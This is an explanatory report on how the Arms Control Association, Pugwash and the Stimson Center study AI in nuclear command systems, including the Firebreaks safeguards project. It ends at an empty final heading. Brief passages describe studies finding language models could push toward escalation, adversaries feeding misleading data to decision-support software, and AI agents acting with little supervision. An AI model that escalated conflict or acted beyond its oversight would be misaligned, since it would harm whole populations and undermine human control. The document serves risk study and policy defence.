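# AI Work at the Arms Control Association, Pugwash and the Stimson Center

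## The three organizations and the problem they took up

The Arms Control Association, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs and the Stimson Center are nongovernmental organizations that grew out of efforts to limit nuclear weapons. In recent years all three have added artificial intelligence (AI) to their agendas. They share a particular interest in what happens to the decision to use nuclear weapons when software helps to detect an attack, interpret it and lay out the possible replies.

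Of the three organizations, only the Arms Control Association is a small American arms control group. Pugwash is an international body. Its American affiliate, US Pugwash, receives grants on its behalf, and Carnegie Corporation of New York's *US Pugwash* lists a 2017 award for core support of the international conferences. The Stimson Center is American but not especially small. It employed 76 people in December 2025, according to its *Our Core Values* page, and nuclear weapons are only one of its subjects.

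### Origins and ordinary work

The Arms Control Association began in 1971 as a project of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank separate from the grant-making Carnegie Corporation, and became independent the next year. Many of its founders were former officials. William C. Foster, the first board chair, had helped negotiate the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty and the 1968 Nonproliferation Treaty. The association's main product is *Arms Control Today*, a monthly journal for policymakers, reporters and the interested public. It also lobbies. According to its own *50 Years of History and Accomplishments*, the association drafted a nonproliferation strategy that Senators Barack Obama and Chuck Hagel introduced as a bill in 2007, and in 2020 it led a successful effort in Congress to bar money for new nuclear tests. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much one group contributed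 to such results. The history also lists defeats, including the failed campaign of the late 1990s for Senate approval of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty.

Pugwash works mainly through conversation. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Albert Einstein issued a manifesto calling on scientists of all political views to meet and discuss the threat from thermonuclear weapons. The first meeting took place in 1957 in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Its leading figure was Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the wartime atomic bomb project for reasons of conscience. Participants attend in a personal capacity, and the charter that Pugwash (2026) adopted in April provides for no formal membership. Many participants advise governments and can pass on what they hear to officials. Diplomats call such unofficial talks among experts from rival states Track II dialogue.

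In *Dialogue Across Divides*, Christiansen and Simonen (2025) credit these meetings with helping to lay the groundwork for treaties from the 1963 test ban to the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. Private talks leave little evidence of influence, so the claim is hard to check. The evidence is better for a Pugwash meeting in Paris in June 1967, which produced a formula for halting escalation in Vietnam. Two French participants with ties to Ho Chi Minh helped to open a channel between Washington and Hanoi. Robert McNamara, then the US defense secretary, later said that these contacts prepared the way for negotiations. Pugwash and Rotblat shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. After 2002 a new secretary general, Paolo Cotta-Ramusino, turned the organization toward conflicts in the Middle East and South Asia. Some older members were unhappy because they thought East–West arms control had become a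 lower priority. The mission statement in the 2026 charter now includes "emerging technologies", the field's umbrella term for AI, cyber operations, hypersonic missiles and similar technologies, alongside weapons of mass destruction. National groups run their own affairs. According to the charter, there are regional, national and local groups in more than thirty countries and regions, while the Pugwash community page puts the number of national groups at more than 50.

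Michael Krepon and Barry Blechman, who had both worked on arms control in the Carter administration, founded the Stimson Center in 1989. Krepon recalled in Arms Control Wonk's *The Stimson Center’s Origin Story* (2021) that they rented six rooms in Washington after their foundation funders agreed to keep supporting them. They named the center after Henry L. Stimson, the secretary of war who oversaw the atomic bomb project, because of his nonpartisan service and because they meant to work on what Krepon called Stimson's final cause, an end to nuclear explosions in war. The early work was largely nuclear. The Stimson Center's *Programs* page now lists more than twenty programs, on subjects including North Korea, shared rivers, the arms trade and waste in the US military budget. Stimson researchers also build datasets, test proposals in the field and train government officials, so their audience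 extends well beyond Congress and the press. Krepon still called the center "a minnow" in budget compared with the think tanks that rank above it.

### Where AI could enter nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the sensors, networks, procedures and people that a state relies on to detect an attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. By some estimates, American NC3 has more than 200 separate ground, space and airborne systems, according to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* expects AI to arrive first in early-warning sensors and in decision support, meaning software that sorts information or proposes options for a human decision-maker.

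The chain starts with early warning. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket launch, ground radars track the object in flight, and aircraft fill gaps in coverage. Software at command centers searches the data for patterns that match a missile. In the United States, an alert goes out only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Machine learning could match patterns faster and merge the data streams, but it could also report an attack that is not happening or miss a real one. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) recall the night in 1983 when a malfunction in the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko system indicated incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. A model would have little data to learn from for such a situation, because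 there have been few nuclear crises. AI could also weaken the two-sensor rule, because if one program interprets both streams, a single error can produce both confirmations.

Intelligence analysis is slower. The uses of AI described in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) include image-recognition models that look for mobile launchers and submarines in satellite pictures, and text-analysis programs that scan diplomatic messages for signs of rising tension. A mistake at this stage can reach leaders as background in a briefing rather than as an alarm. For example, leaders might wrongly read that the other side is dispersing its missiles or that its tone has changed. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), an *Arms Control Today* article by a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, treats this indirect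 influence as harder to police than automated launch, because leaders may not know that AI has shaped what they are reading. Rivals could also feed fabricated audio or video into the analysis. Even accurate surveillance can be dangerous, because a state that believes its submarines and mobile launchers have become visible may feel pressure to use them before it loses them.

When AI generates options for commanders, the danger lies largely in what it leaves out. According to Saltini and colleagues, US command centers already have programs that rapidly present options and their consequences when time is short, and AI could re-rank those options continuously as reports come in. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball, the Arms Control Association's executive director, warned that commanders under pressure may receive menus that leave out creative solutions. Su and colleagues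 add that several studies and war games have found that language models could contribute to escalation or nuclear use. At least one of those studies dates from 2024, several generations of models ago, so it is weak evidence about how current systems behave.

In communications, AI could route messages around jammed or destroyed links faster than human operators can, and existing programs compose authenticated launch messages once a person has decided. Better routing would help a leader call off an attack as much as order one. But a routing fault could delay the correction to an earlier warning, and automatic drafting leaves less time for an officer to object.

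Su and colleagues note that faster detection might give leaders more time to decide how to respond, while Kimball expects AI-enabled warfare to leave them less. Both could be right, because a country could gain minutes from its own fast warning system and lose them to an adversary's equally fast forces.

There is less agreement on how far any of this has gone. Shanahan saw no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. That same month, Mishra and Reiner described automation and AI as having been integral to nuclear operations for decades. Much of this difference is over definitions, since Mishra and Reiner count rule-based missile-warning programs as AI. Their most concrete modern case is Pathfinder, which merges data from more than 300 sensors for the North American Aerospace Defense Command. Saltini and colleagues go further and think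 it highly likely that cutting-edge AI is already being integrated. They rely on US Strategic Command's stated plans and on US nuclear weapons laboratories' tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models. The plans are relevant evidence, but the tests are much weaker evidence because trying a model in research is very different from using it in a warning center.

### A launch that a person approves

The common safeguard is to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must make or approve the decision to use nuclear weapons. A launch decision can satisfy that rule and still depend largely on software.

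Suppose two nuclear-armed states are already fighting a conventional war. For two days, an image-recognition model on one side has labeled the movements of enemy missile trucks as preparation for launch, and the label has reached the president's briefings with no mention of its origin. Then a satellite detects several hot spots, which are fires at fuel depots. A fusion program pairs them with faint radar tracks and reports a probable attack with high confidence. This satisfies a two-sensor rule, although one program did the pairing. Decision-support software calculates fourteen minutes to impact and displays three replies, each a nuclear strike of a different size. It doesn't list waiting as an option because its designers built it to rank strike plans. When the president asks whether the attack is real, an adviser reads the confidence figure off the same screen. The president picks the middle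 option, and another program writes the order within seconds.

Formally, a person made that decision. Meaningful human control also requires that the person have the time, understanding, independent information and authority to reject what the machine suggests. This president had the authority but little of the rest. A radar officer reading the raw tracks over a separate line would have supplied independent information, and a fourth option on the menu would have made delay a visible choice. This is one of the harder cases, since leaders may have only minutes in some crises but days or weeks in others, as Shanahan points out. Governments also have not settled what they mean by these terms. Su and colleagues observe that one country may equate human control with a person in the loop and another with a person "on the loop", who supervises a system and can step in.

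The adviser's faith in the confidence figure is an example of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence. Shanahan and Kimball both expect stress to make it worse. In an experiment, however, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared respondents at the US Military Academy with the general public and found the military group less susceptible to automation bias and better calibrated in its views of AI. This is evidence against the assumption that soldiers will simply accept a machine's advice, and it suggests that training helps, but a president may have had no such training. The experiment also covered algorithm aversion, the opposite habit of rejecting machine advice, and the results indicate that reducing one bias does not automatically reduce the other. The unattributed briefing and the missing option could mislead even a president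 with no automation bias.

### Autonomous weapons and frontier models

Autonomous conventional weapons raise the separate question of whether a machine may select and attack a target without a further human decision. Much of the vocabulary of human control comes from international talks on these weapons, and it applies awkwardly to nuclear weapons. A commander can limit a drone in advance to a certain area and type of target, but a nuclear launch is a single political decision, and the difficulty lies in the information and choices that lead to it.

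The two problems are connected. AI-guided conventional weapons could hit nuclear bases or warning radars and provoke a nuclear response. Kimball asserts that India carried out an attack of this kind in its 2025 war with Pakistan, but gives no details. Many NC3 systems also serve conventional forces, so an adversary may struggle to tell a conventional operation from a nuclear one.

Frontier AI governance deals with how companies train, test and release the most capable general-purpose models, and whether anyone can keep them under control. Kimball argues that governments can no longer treat it separately from the prevention of nuclear war. Mishra and Reiner, by contrast, left artificial general intelligence and superintelligence out for an April 2025 workshop on NC3 to concentrate on specialized tools. The narrower scope is practical because the two problems need different remedies. A limit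 on training large models would not affect a rule-based program in a warning center, nor would a ban on machine launch authority restrict a company's next release. The two problems overlap most immediately where government staff use commercial language models. Shanahan fears that the models' output could enter nuclear assessments unmarked, and he wants US security leaders to require disclosure.

The organizations often group these subjects under broad headings. Pugwash's *Science and Security* page lists AI with quantum technologies, synthetic biology and nanotechnology. The Arms Control Association's 2021 project on emerging technologies covered autonomous weapons, hypersonic weapons and offensive cyber weapons. Recent titles on the Stimson Center's *AI Security* page concern South Korean industry, online scams and women's jobs, and none mentions nuclear command. Counting AI publications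 would therefore overstate the organizations' work on NC3, especially Stimson's.

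## Reports and journal articles at the Arms Control Association

The Arms Control Association first took up AI in its journal, *Arms Control Today*. At the start of the 2010s, the journal's coverage of new technology was mainly about satellites, cyberattacks and missiles, and the association's *Emerging Technology* archive lists nothing on AI for 2010 to 2012. In October 2016, *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (Sauer, 2016), by an outside author, raised the subject and called for a ban on autonomous weapons. More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers had warned of a military AI arms race the year before.

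Steady coverage began in December 2018 with an article by Michael Klare, a senior visiting fellow at the association, that introduced readers to emerging technologies as a group. In the updated version, published in *Assessing the Dangers*, Klare (2023) gave AI a central place because it figures in the design and use of all the other technologies.

### Michael Klare's series

From 1985 to 2018, Klare was a professor of peace and world security studies, a post shared by four colleges and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. He is also the defense correspondent of *The Nation*, according to the Forum on the Arms Trade's *Michael Klare* page, and most of the publications listed there are commentary on US foreign and military policy. His writing on AI draws on budget requests, testimony to Congress and other analysts' studies, so it is a good guide to the Pentagon's plans but a weaker guide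 to how well the software works.

Kimball conceived the series, which ran to six articles in two years. After the introduction, it covered autonomous weapons in March 2019, hypersonic missiles in June, cyberattacks in November and the automation of nuclear command in April 2020. The final article, in December 2020, proposed a strategy for controlling all of them. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* (Klare, 2019) opened with the Sea Hunter, a 132-foot US Navy vessel with no permanent crew. The main legal issue with such machines is whether they can tell soldiers from civilians in battle.

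The series turned to NC3 in its April 2020 article. Two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, had suggested in 2019 that the United States might need an AI system that could detect an attack, choose a response from a predetermined set and direct the forces. At a Georgetown University conference that September, Klare asked Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, whether he had doubts about AI in nuclear command. Shanahan was enthusiastic about military AI, but he said that nuclear command was the "one area where I pause", and he rejected the Lowther and McGiffin proposal outright.

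Klare attributes the appeal of automation to two pressures on commanders, who receive more sensor data than they can read and have less time to read it. The existing American system was built to give leaders up to 30 minutes to respond after the launch of an intercontinental missile, but some newer missiles could reach their targets in five. Software that sorts the data and suggests responses seems to address both problems.

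His most specific evidence concerns a Pentagon program called Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which is meant to link sensors from all the services and give commanders a list of options. The program is mainly for conventional war, but Gen. John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in 2020 that NC3 would operate in "significant elements" of it, and the head of US Strategic Command told senators in 2022 that the two systems had to overlap. Klare infers that data from a conventional battle could pass automatically into nuclear warning systems and raise the alert level. The inference is reasonable, though Hyten also said some nuclear elements would have to stay separate.

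In objecting to automated nuclear command, Klare argues that machines cannot doubt a warning as a human officer can, but engineers can build a program to report low confidence or wait for a second source. His point that there are too few real crises to learn from is harder to answer, because war games, the obvious substitute, cannot accurately predict what leaders will do. He also borrows the idea of a "flash war" from Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security. In the stock market crash of May 6, 2010, competing trading programs reacted to one another and prices fell by about a tenth within minutes. Warning systems in rival countries might similarly classify each side's precautions as preparations to attack. Scharre's remedy also comes from the stock exchanges, which now halt trading automatically after a sharp fall. A military equivalent would block any extreme step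 until a person gave authenticated approval.

### Five workshops on six technologies

Klare wrote largely from documents, but for its next project the association gathered experts. The German Federal Foreign Office funded the project, which ran from March 2021 through December 2022 as part of a larger study by the European Leadership Network, a think tank. *Arms Control Tomorrow* (Bugos, 2023) reported the results in May 2023. Shannon Bugos was then a senior policy analyst at the association, where she also worked on disarmament and hypersonic weapons.

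The association held five virtual workshops with 12 to 20 participants each, including former officials and diplomats, policy analysts and technical experts from several parts of the world. Four workshops each covered one technology: hypersonic weapons, cyberattacks on nuclear systems, weapons against satellites, and military AI. The fifth covered both drones and lethal autonomous weapons. Participants spent one part of each session defining the technology and discussing how it might make nuclear war more likely, and the other part looking for arms control measures that could reduce the danger. Small groups continued the discussion after the presentations. The meetings followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it.

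The project leaders then selected the risks that participants had mentioned repeatedly and with great concern, and grouped them under four headings: a faster pace of conflict, greater uncertainty, a smaller human role and an arms race. This procedure records what the invited experts worried about but does not measure how likely those risks are. Because the Chatham House Rule applied, outsiders cannot tell whether the AI specialists and the retired diplomats worried about the same things.

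Bugos describes a gradual transfer of work from leaders to AI. Leaders who have too much information first let software collect and sort it. Later the software assesses possible actions, then recommends one, and in the worst case carries it out. She warns of automation bias and its opposite, undue distrust of the machine. She also acknowledges possible benefits, including better early warning and better tools for verifying treaties.

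The proposals fall into two periods. Within about five years, Bugos thought, governments could improve crisis hotlines, agree on definitions, set norms of conduct, take steps on their own and exchange information. Several of her examples concern AI directly:

- Governments could require meaningful human control of autonomous weapons and update their methods for testing AI-enabled ones.
- American, Russian and Chinese scientists could exchange information on AI safety and on AI that might enter NC3.
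- The five nuclear-armed states that the Nonproliferation Treaty recognizes could outline their AI strategies to one another.
- Russia could explain when its semi-automatic "Dead Hand" system would order a launch, without giving away secrets.

More formal agreements might follow within ten years, or later. Her overview of the whole set gives two examples, neither of them about AI: conduct in space and limits on long-range hypersonic missiles. By her account, the term AI covers so many techniques that diplomats struggle to define what they would restrict, and a government has no way to verify the quality of the AI in a rival's systems. Inspectors cannot count software the way they count missiles. Some participants also doubted that norms would survive the start of a war.

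### *Assessing the Dangers*

On February 7, 2023, three months before the workshop report, the Arms Control Association published Klare's six articles as a single updated report. It covers autonomous weapons, hypersonic missiles, cyberattacks and automated battlefield decision-making. AI is prominent throughout, but the report covers its use in nuclear command fairly briefly. The two chapters that deal directly with AI, on autonomous weapons and on automated command, take up 20 of the six chapters' 55 pages, and the chapter on command is eight pages long.

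*A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies* (Klare, 2020) had already set out the four paths to nuclear war that the report relies on. Three of them depend on the overlap between conventional and nuclear command systems, which James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment calls entanglement. One side, hoping only to win the conventional battle, might attack shared radars, communications links and command posts with swarms of autonomous aircraft or vessels, hypersonic missiles or malicious software. The other side might mistake this for the start of a nuclear strike and launch its own nuclear weapons before it lost them. In the fourth path, decision-support software that cannot gauge the political situation, or that an enemy has fed misleading data, proposes an extreme response to an ambiguous signal, and commanders under pressure accept it.

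The argument is weakest in its step from confusion to launch. Klare himself thinks that no major power would deliberately start a nuclear exchange, since the destruction at home would be so great. The same fear should make a leader hesitate over an ambiguous warning, especially if the country has submarines that would survive a first strike and could retaliate later. The danger therefore depends a good deal on whether new sensors and autonomous weapons can threaten those submarines. The war in Ukraine offers little evidence either way. Russia fired new hypersonic missiles there in 2022, and Bugos cites the top US general's view that they had made no significant difference. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so the attacks could not show how a nuclear-armed country would have interpreted them.

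Klare describes the barrier between conventional and nuclear war as a firebreak, a word the association later used for its Firebreaks project on AI. To keep that barrier wide he proposes a series of measures, running from the easiest to the hardest:

1. Educate officials and the public about the risks.
2. Hold Track II talks among experts, and later Track 1.5 talks that include people with government ties.
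3. Take unilateral steps, or joint steps among like-minded states, such as guidelines for military AI.
4. Resume or begin official talks on strategic stability among the United States, Russia and China.
5. Negotiate agreements, at first nonbinding and eventually binding.

In the 2020 version, the official talks came before the unilateral steps. Klare reversed the order after the Biden administration had suspended its dialogue with Russia over the invasion of Ukraine, which suggests he adjusted the plan to what seemed possible. His priorities for binding agreements are a ban on attacking another state's nuclear command systems, protection for missile submarines and mobile missiles against swarms, and strict limits on automated decision support. The limits would cover any system able to "inform or initiate" major battlefield decisions. That wording is very broad, since almost any military software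 informs a decision, and Klare gives no test for separating a map display from a program that ranks nuclear strikes.

For NC3, he relies on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that reported to Congress in 2021. It wanted the United States to declare publicly that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. It also proposed automatic "tripwires" to prevent systems from escalating a conflict without human intervention, and research on how to verify future agreements.

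DefenseScoop's *Unchecked military adoption of emerging technologies comes with catastrophic risks, report warns* brought Klare's argument to readers who follow Pentagon technology, part of the report's intended audience. The article quotes him at length and mentions the Pentagon's own ethics work, but it includes no official's response to his proposals. It shows that the report drew attention, but nothing in it indicates that anyone in government changed course.

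### What has changed since 2023

Both reports date from an earlier stage of the debate and were written in the hope that Washington and Moscow would negotiate a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals, which expired in 2026. Diplomacy on AI has made some progress. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a nuclear launch. Their agreement is close to what the commission had asked for, but it is nonbinding and does not include Russia.

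In February 2023, the United States issued a declaration on military AI that included clauses on human control of nuclear weapons. Bugos welcomed it as a basis for later agreements, but according to Shanahan, the final version doesn't mention nuclear weapons. The 2026 review conference of the Nonproliferation Treaty also failed to address AI and nuclear weapons, as Julia Elizabeth Rodríguez Acosta notes in an article listed in the Arms Control Association's archive.

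Governments have made more progress on autonomous weapons, but slowly. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes how three years of expert talks ended in September with a weakened final report and a record number of states in favor of negotiating binding rules. The final report left open the possibility of more concrete action in November.

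The decision support that Klare had described as a technology in its infancy has since been used in war. A 2026 news item in the Arms Control Association's archive cites senior US officials who said that the Pentagon had relied on an AI program to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons used against them. Those attacks were conventional and do not show that similar software has entered nuclear command, but they make Klare's concern about the connection between such software and nuclear command more pressing.

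### Shanahan on what a launch ban would miss

Shanahan had retired from the Air Force by the time he wrote for the journal in September 2025. He had founded and led the Pentagon's first operational AI program, which brought AI into intelligence collection and analysis. His article returns to the question Klare had asked him six years earlier and gives a more complicated answer than he gave then.

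Shanahan welcomes the agreement between Biden and Xi but thinks it deals with the easier part of the problem, automated launch. He worries more that AI elsewhere will give leaders false confidence in what they know. To explain why, he distinguishes nuclear command and control from NC3. Nuclear command and control is the president's authority over nuclear forces and the work of monitoring, planning and deciding, while NC3 is the means of carrying it out. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems. Many conventional sensors, weapons and networks also feed information into these systems but don't count as part of NC3, so a rule that covers only official NC3 systems would miss most of the sources of error.

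Errors could then spread from one model to the next. One might misidentify an object, a second might treat that label as fact when it estimates an enemy's plans, and a third might base its recommendations on that estimate. Shanahan fears that several models working together could also produce results that nobody programmed or expected. He adds a newer concern about AI agents, which can take the initiative and act across networks with little supervision. He thinks it is much easier to direct an agent toward a task than to enforce a list of things it must never do. He gives no example of such a failure in a nuclear system and bases his argument on how the systems connect and on his experience with them. He also writes that there was no evidence that militaries had fielded any true self-learning AI.

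This is also why he calls exercises, war games and tabletop simulations "crucial, yet insufficient". No existing model or simulation can reproduce the whole of nuclear command during a real crisis, so people have to rehearse parts of it. A tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through a scenario, might show whether officers question a doubtful warning under time pressure. But it can test only the connections its designers thought to include. If the danger comes from an unnoticed link between two systems, the exercise will miss it, and a good result may even add to the false confidence.

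Shanahan wants military and intelligence leaders to begin detailed studies now, with help from technology companies and universities. The studies would trace how AI in conventional systems could influence nuclear decisions, from the most likely routes to the most dangerous, and look closely at how people and machines work together. Teams would try to deceive or break the systems. Where the combined risk was too high, the government would restrict or forbid the use of AI.

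These studies face some of the same difficulty as the exercises. If nobody can model the whole system, any map of it will have gaps. Shanahan proposes to keep revising the studies and to prepare people to step in as soon as a system behaves unexpectedly. Stepping in depends on someone noticing in time, and he warns that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence. The studies would still be worth having because they could find some of the faults in advance, but they could not certify the system as safe.

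Shanahan also considers an objection from the strategist Colin Gray, who argued in 1980 that rapid technological change need not be destabilizing. Gray thought rivals might keep a tolerable balance through competition alone, even if neither could predict what the other would build next. Shanahan replies that this works better for technologies whose performance people understand, such as late nineteenth-century warships. Nobody yet knows how well military AI performs, he argues, and leaders in China and the United States exaggerate what it can do.

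He also doesn't want people to reject machines on instinct, which he thinks could be equally disastrous. He sees clear value and little risk in using AI for warhead design and weapon security. He judged the language models of 2025 too brittle for nuclear intelligence work, but newer ones are more capable. The case for his proposed disclosure rule is stronger, because leaders need to know where a conclusion came from even if the software is usually right.

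### Who writes about AI for the association

The association's archive shows roughly who has done this work. The table counts signed pieces whose title or summary deals with AI or autonomous weapons, if the date or the events covered make the year clear. It leaves out full reports, issue briefs, memoranda and unsigned news. The last column includes everyone without a stated post at the association.

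| Year | Staff | Klare, as visiting fellow | Other authors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2018 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2019 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2020 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2021 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2023 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2024 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2025 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2026 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

These figures are minimums, and a zero does not mean that the journal published nothing on AI that year. The archive mixes journal articles with other web pieces, leaves many pages undated and often omits the names of news writers. For instance, *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* (Klare, 2022), on failed UN talks, is signed but appears without a name in the Arms Control Association's list. The unsigned news probably includes more work by Klare and the staff. The table also omits an article by José Ignacio Salamanca Friedlaender from around the turn of 2026, because its year is uncertain.

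Even so, the authorship of the longer articles has clearly changed. Klare wrote all the early ones in the count, but other people wrote most of the recent ones. In 2025 these were Shanahan and the Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt, whose article on regulating autonomous weapons is listed in the contents of the Arms Control Association's *Life After New START* (2025) issue. Kimball's 2026 article, which contains his own proposals, is the only staff piece in the count.

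This is an efficient way for a small organization to work, because it gets the judgment of a general who has run military AI programs without having to employ him. A monthly journal can also respond quickly. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) covered a July meeting in Rome in the September issue, while the workshop project took more than two years from start to final report. The association also works on the subject outside the journal. In 2024 it sent the United Nations a memorandum on nuclear weapons and autonomous systems, and it urged the Senate to adopt an amendment by Senator Ed Markey that would make a human in the loop US policy for all decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both items are in the association's archive.

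The drawback is that the association depends on other people's findings about the technology. Klare's discussion of automation bias, for example, relies on a 2018 study by the RAND Corporation, and his account of how AI might offer commanders a menu of options comes from the Congressional Research Service. The workshops collected expert opinion. Neither project tested a model, measured how often a warning program fails or ran an experiment on how officers respond to its advice. An organization without its own engineers could commission some of that work, but it could not study the systems that matter most, because governments keep them secret. In the piece listed by the Arms Control Association, Salamanca Friedlaender argues that outsiders cannot confirm governments' promises of human control and rigorous oversight while the systems are fully classified.

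## Grant money and partners in the Firebreaks project

With its Firebreaks project, the Arms Control Association is trying to move from describing the dangers of AI in nuclear operations to proposing specific safeguards. Carnegie Corporation of New York is paying $500,000 for two years of work by the association and two partners. The project uses Klare's word "firebreak" for safeguards against the worst effects of AI, such as a technical or procedural barrier that keeps a software error from leading to nuclear escalation.

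### From the call to the award

The money came from an open competition. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Call for Proposals* (2025), published on January 22, offered up to $500,000 each for projects on emerging technologies and nuclear risk. The foundation planned five to seven awards worth up to $2.5 million in total. Applicants had until February 28 to submit a proposal of no more than 1,000 words.

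Carnegie encouraged applicants to combine technical and policy expertise, put early- or mid-career experts in charge, and aim for recommendations that governments and industry could act on. The lead organization had to be American, but foreign partners were welcome. Applicants could build on earlier work if they expanded it or took it in a new direction. Carnegie said it would prefer organizations it was not already funding.

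The association received a grant despite that preference. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Arms Control Association* lists the foundation's grants to the group since 2009. When the call opened, the association was halfway through its second year of general support, which it could spend on any of its work, and Carnegie renewed that support in June 2025. Firebreaks instead has a project grant, which funds a stated task over a fixed period. The record dates the award to September 11, 2025, and describes it as "one time funding" for 24 months, so the money should last until about September 2027.

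In October 2025 Carnegie Corporation of New York announced seven grants totaling $3.2 million, about $700,000 more than it had planned. The table draws on its *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded* (2025).

| Lead organization | Named partners | Amount | Subject |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Arms Control Association | European Leadership Network; Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment | $500,000 | Safety recommendations for AI in nuclear operations |
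| Federation of American Scientists | British American Security Information Council | $500,000 | Effects of new technologies on mobile launchers, on land and at sea |
| Foreign Policy Research Institute | None | $320,000 | Space security and commercial space companies |
| Princeton University | None | $500,000 | What key new technologies can do, and what that means for nuclear stability |
| RAND Corporation | Atlantic Council | $500,000 | Whether new technologies can strengthen deterrence without a large nuclear buildup |
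| Rhode Island School of Design | None | $500,000 | Nuclear decision-making and escalation in a crisis |
| University of Texas at Austin | Nuclear Threat Initiative | $390,000 | Effects of nuclear explosions in space |

Only the association's stated purpose mentions AI, but others will probably deal with it as one technology among several. The Rhode Island team, for instance, includes Alice Saltini, who co-wrote the NC3 primer, and its members told Carnegie that policymakers widely misunderstand the newest "reasoning" models.

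### A menu, an exercise and a second opinion

The three partners justify the project on the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* page by arguing that researchers have studied at length how AI could cause accidental escalation, but recommendations have been "tentative and scattershot". In 2024 Congress restated that AI must not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The partners consider this necessary but too abstract to prevent every kind of accident.

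They plan to start by gathering specialists in AI policy and nuclear operations to draft a menu of specific measures. Next they will use tabletop exercises and other feedback to judge whether the measures would be adequate and appropriate in the United States. Finally, they will ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the same measures would work there.

The partners have not published their scenarios, but a test of Shanahan's proposed disclosure rule for AI might give two groups of former officials the same ambiguous warning of an attack, with the passages that a model wrote labeled in only one group's briefing. If both groups reach the same decision at the same speed, the labels may have had little effect. If the group with the labeled briefing asks for the original radar data and runs out of time, the designers have learned that labels need to come with a quick way to check the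 marked passages.

An exercise like this can reveal a confusing rule or an unrealistic deadline, but it can't show how often a warning program fails. Results from a few small groups also could not establish that a measure makes nuclear war less likely.

The last step matters because nuclear states make decisions in different ways. At an association event in September 2026, Shanahan noted that no other nuclear country organizes its process exactly as the United States does (*Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, 2026). A safeguard built around one president's authority might need substantial changes where several people must agree. The partners plan to consult experts on those countries' nuclear operations, which is easier to arrange than talks with their officials. Their advice could produce an informed guess about what Moscow or Beijing would accept, but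 neither government would have agreed to anything.

### The partners and the people

The association received the grant. The European Leadership Network's main job is to recruit specialists for the later, international phase through its contacts in Europe. The two organizations had worked together on the association's 2021 and 2022 workshops.

The project's third partner has changed from the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment to the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California. Carnegie's October 2025 announcement and the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Guardrails Against Catastrophe* (2025), a newsletter emailed on October 21, both named the center. The earliest public sign of the change came six days later, when Carnegie published answers from its new grantees. The respondents included someone from the lab, which was not on the list of winners, and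 nobody from the center. The Arms Control Association's *Firebreaks* page, which the association's archive dates to February 2026, lists the lab in the center's place. None of the organizations has publicly given a reason.

The change brought in a partner with a different background. The center, CARMA, studies the risks that very powerful AI could pose to society, combining policy research with risk management and technical safety, while the Berkeley lab has worked on AI as a problem between rival states. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reported on a workshop about ways to reduce mistrust over AI. It was written by people from the lab, elsewhere at Berkeley, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The lab therefore has experience working with AI companies, but the partners have not explained how the lab and the association will divide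 the work.

The partners have not publicly named a director either. The association's most visible participant is Xiaodon Liang, its senior policy analyst, who spoke for it in Carnegie Corporation of New York's *How Are Modern Technologies Affecting Nuclear Risks?* (2025). He has a doctorate in international relations and wrote his dissertation on the politics of arms industries. His job also covers the US nuclear budget, arms control policy and relations with Russia and China, so he probably doesn't spend all his time on AI.

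Liang told Carnegie that some AI failures have technical solutions while others may require human intervention or oversight, and that the responsible authorities must be able to understand and audit any safeguards they adopt. Daniel Kroth of the Berkeley lab argued that leaders respond to what they believe a technology can do, and that their experience and professional culture shape those beliefs. Julia Berghofer of the European Leadership Network thought the biggest obstacle was that few experts on nuclear weapons or AI know the other field well.

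Their answers suggest different kinds of safeguard. Liang's concern leads toward rules for inspecting software, while Kroth's could lead toward training for leaders or better communication with rivals. A menu can include all of these, but someone will eventually have to rank them, because governments are unlikely to adopt a long list at once.

### Results by December 2026

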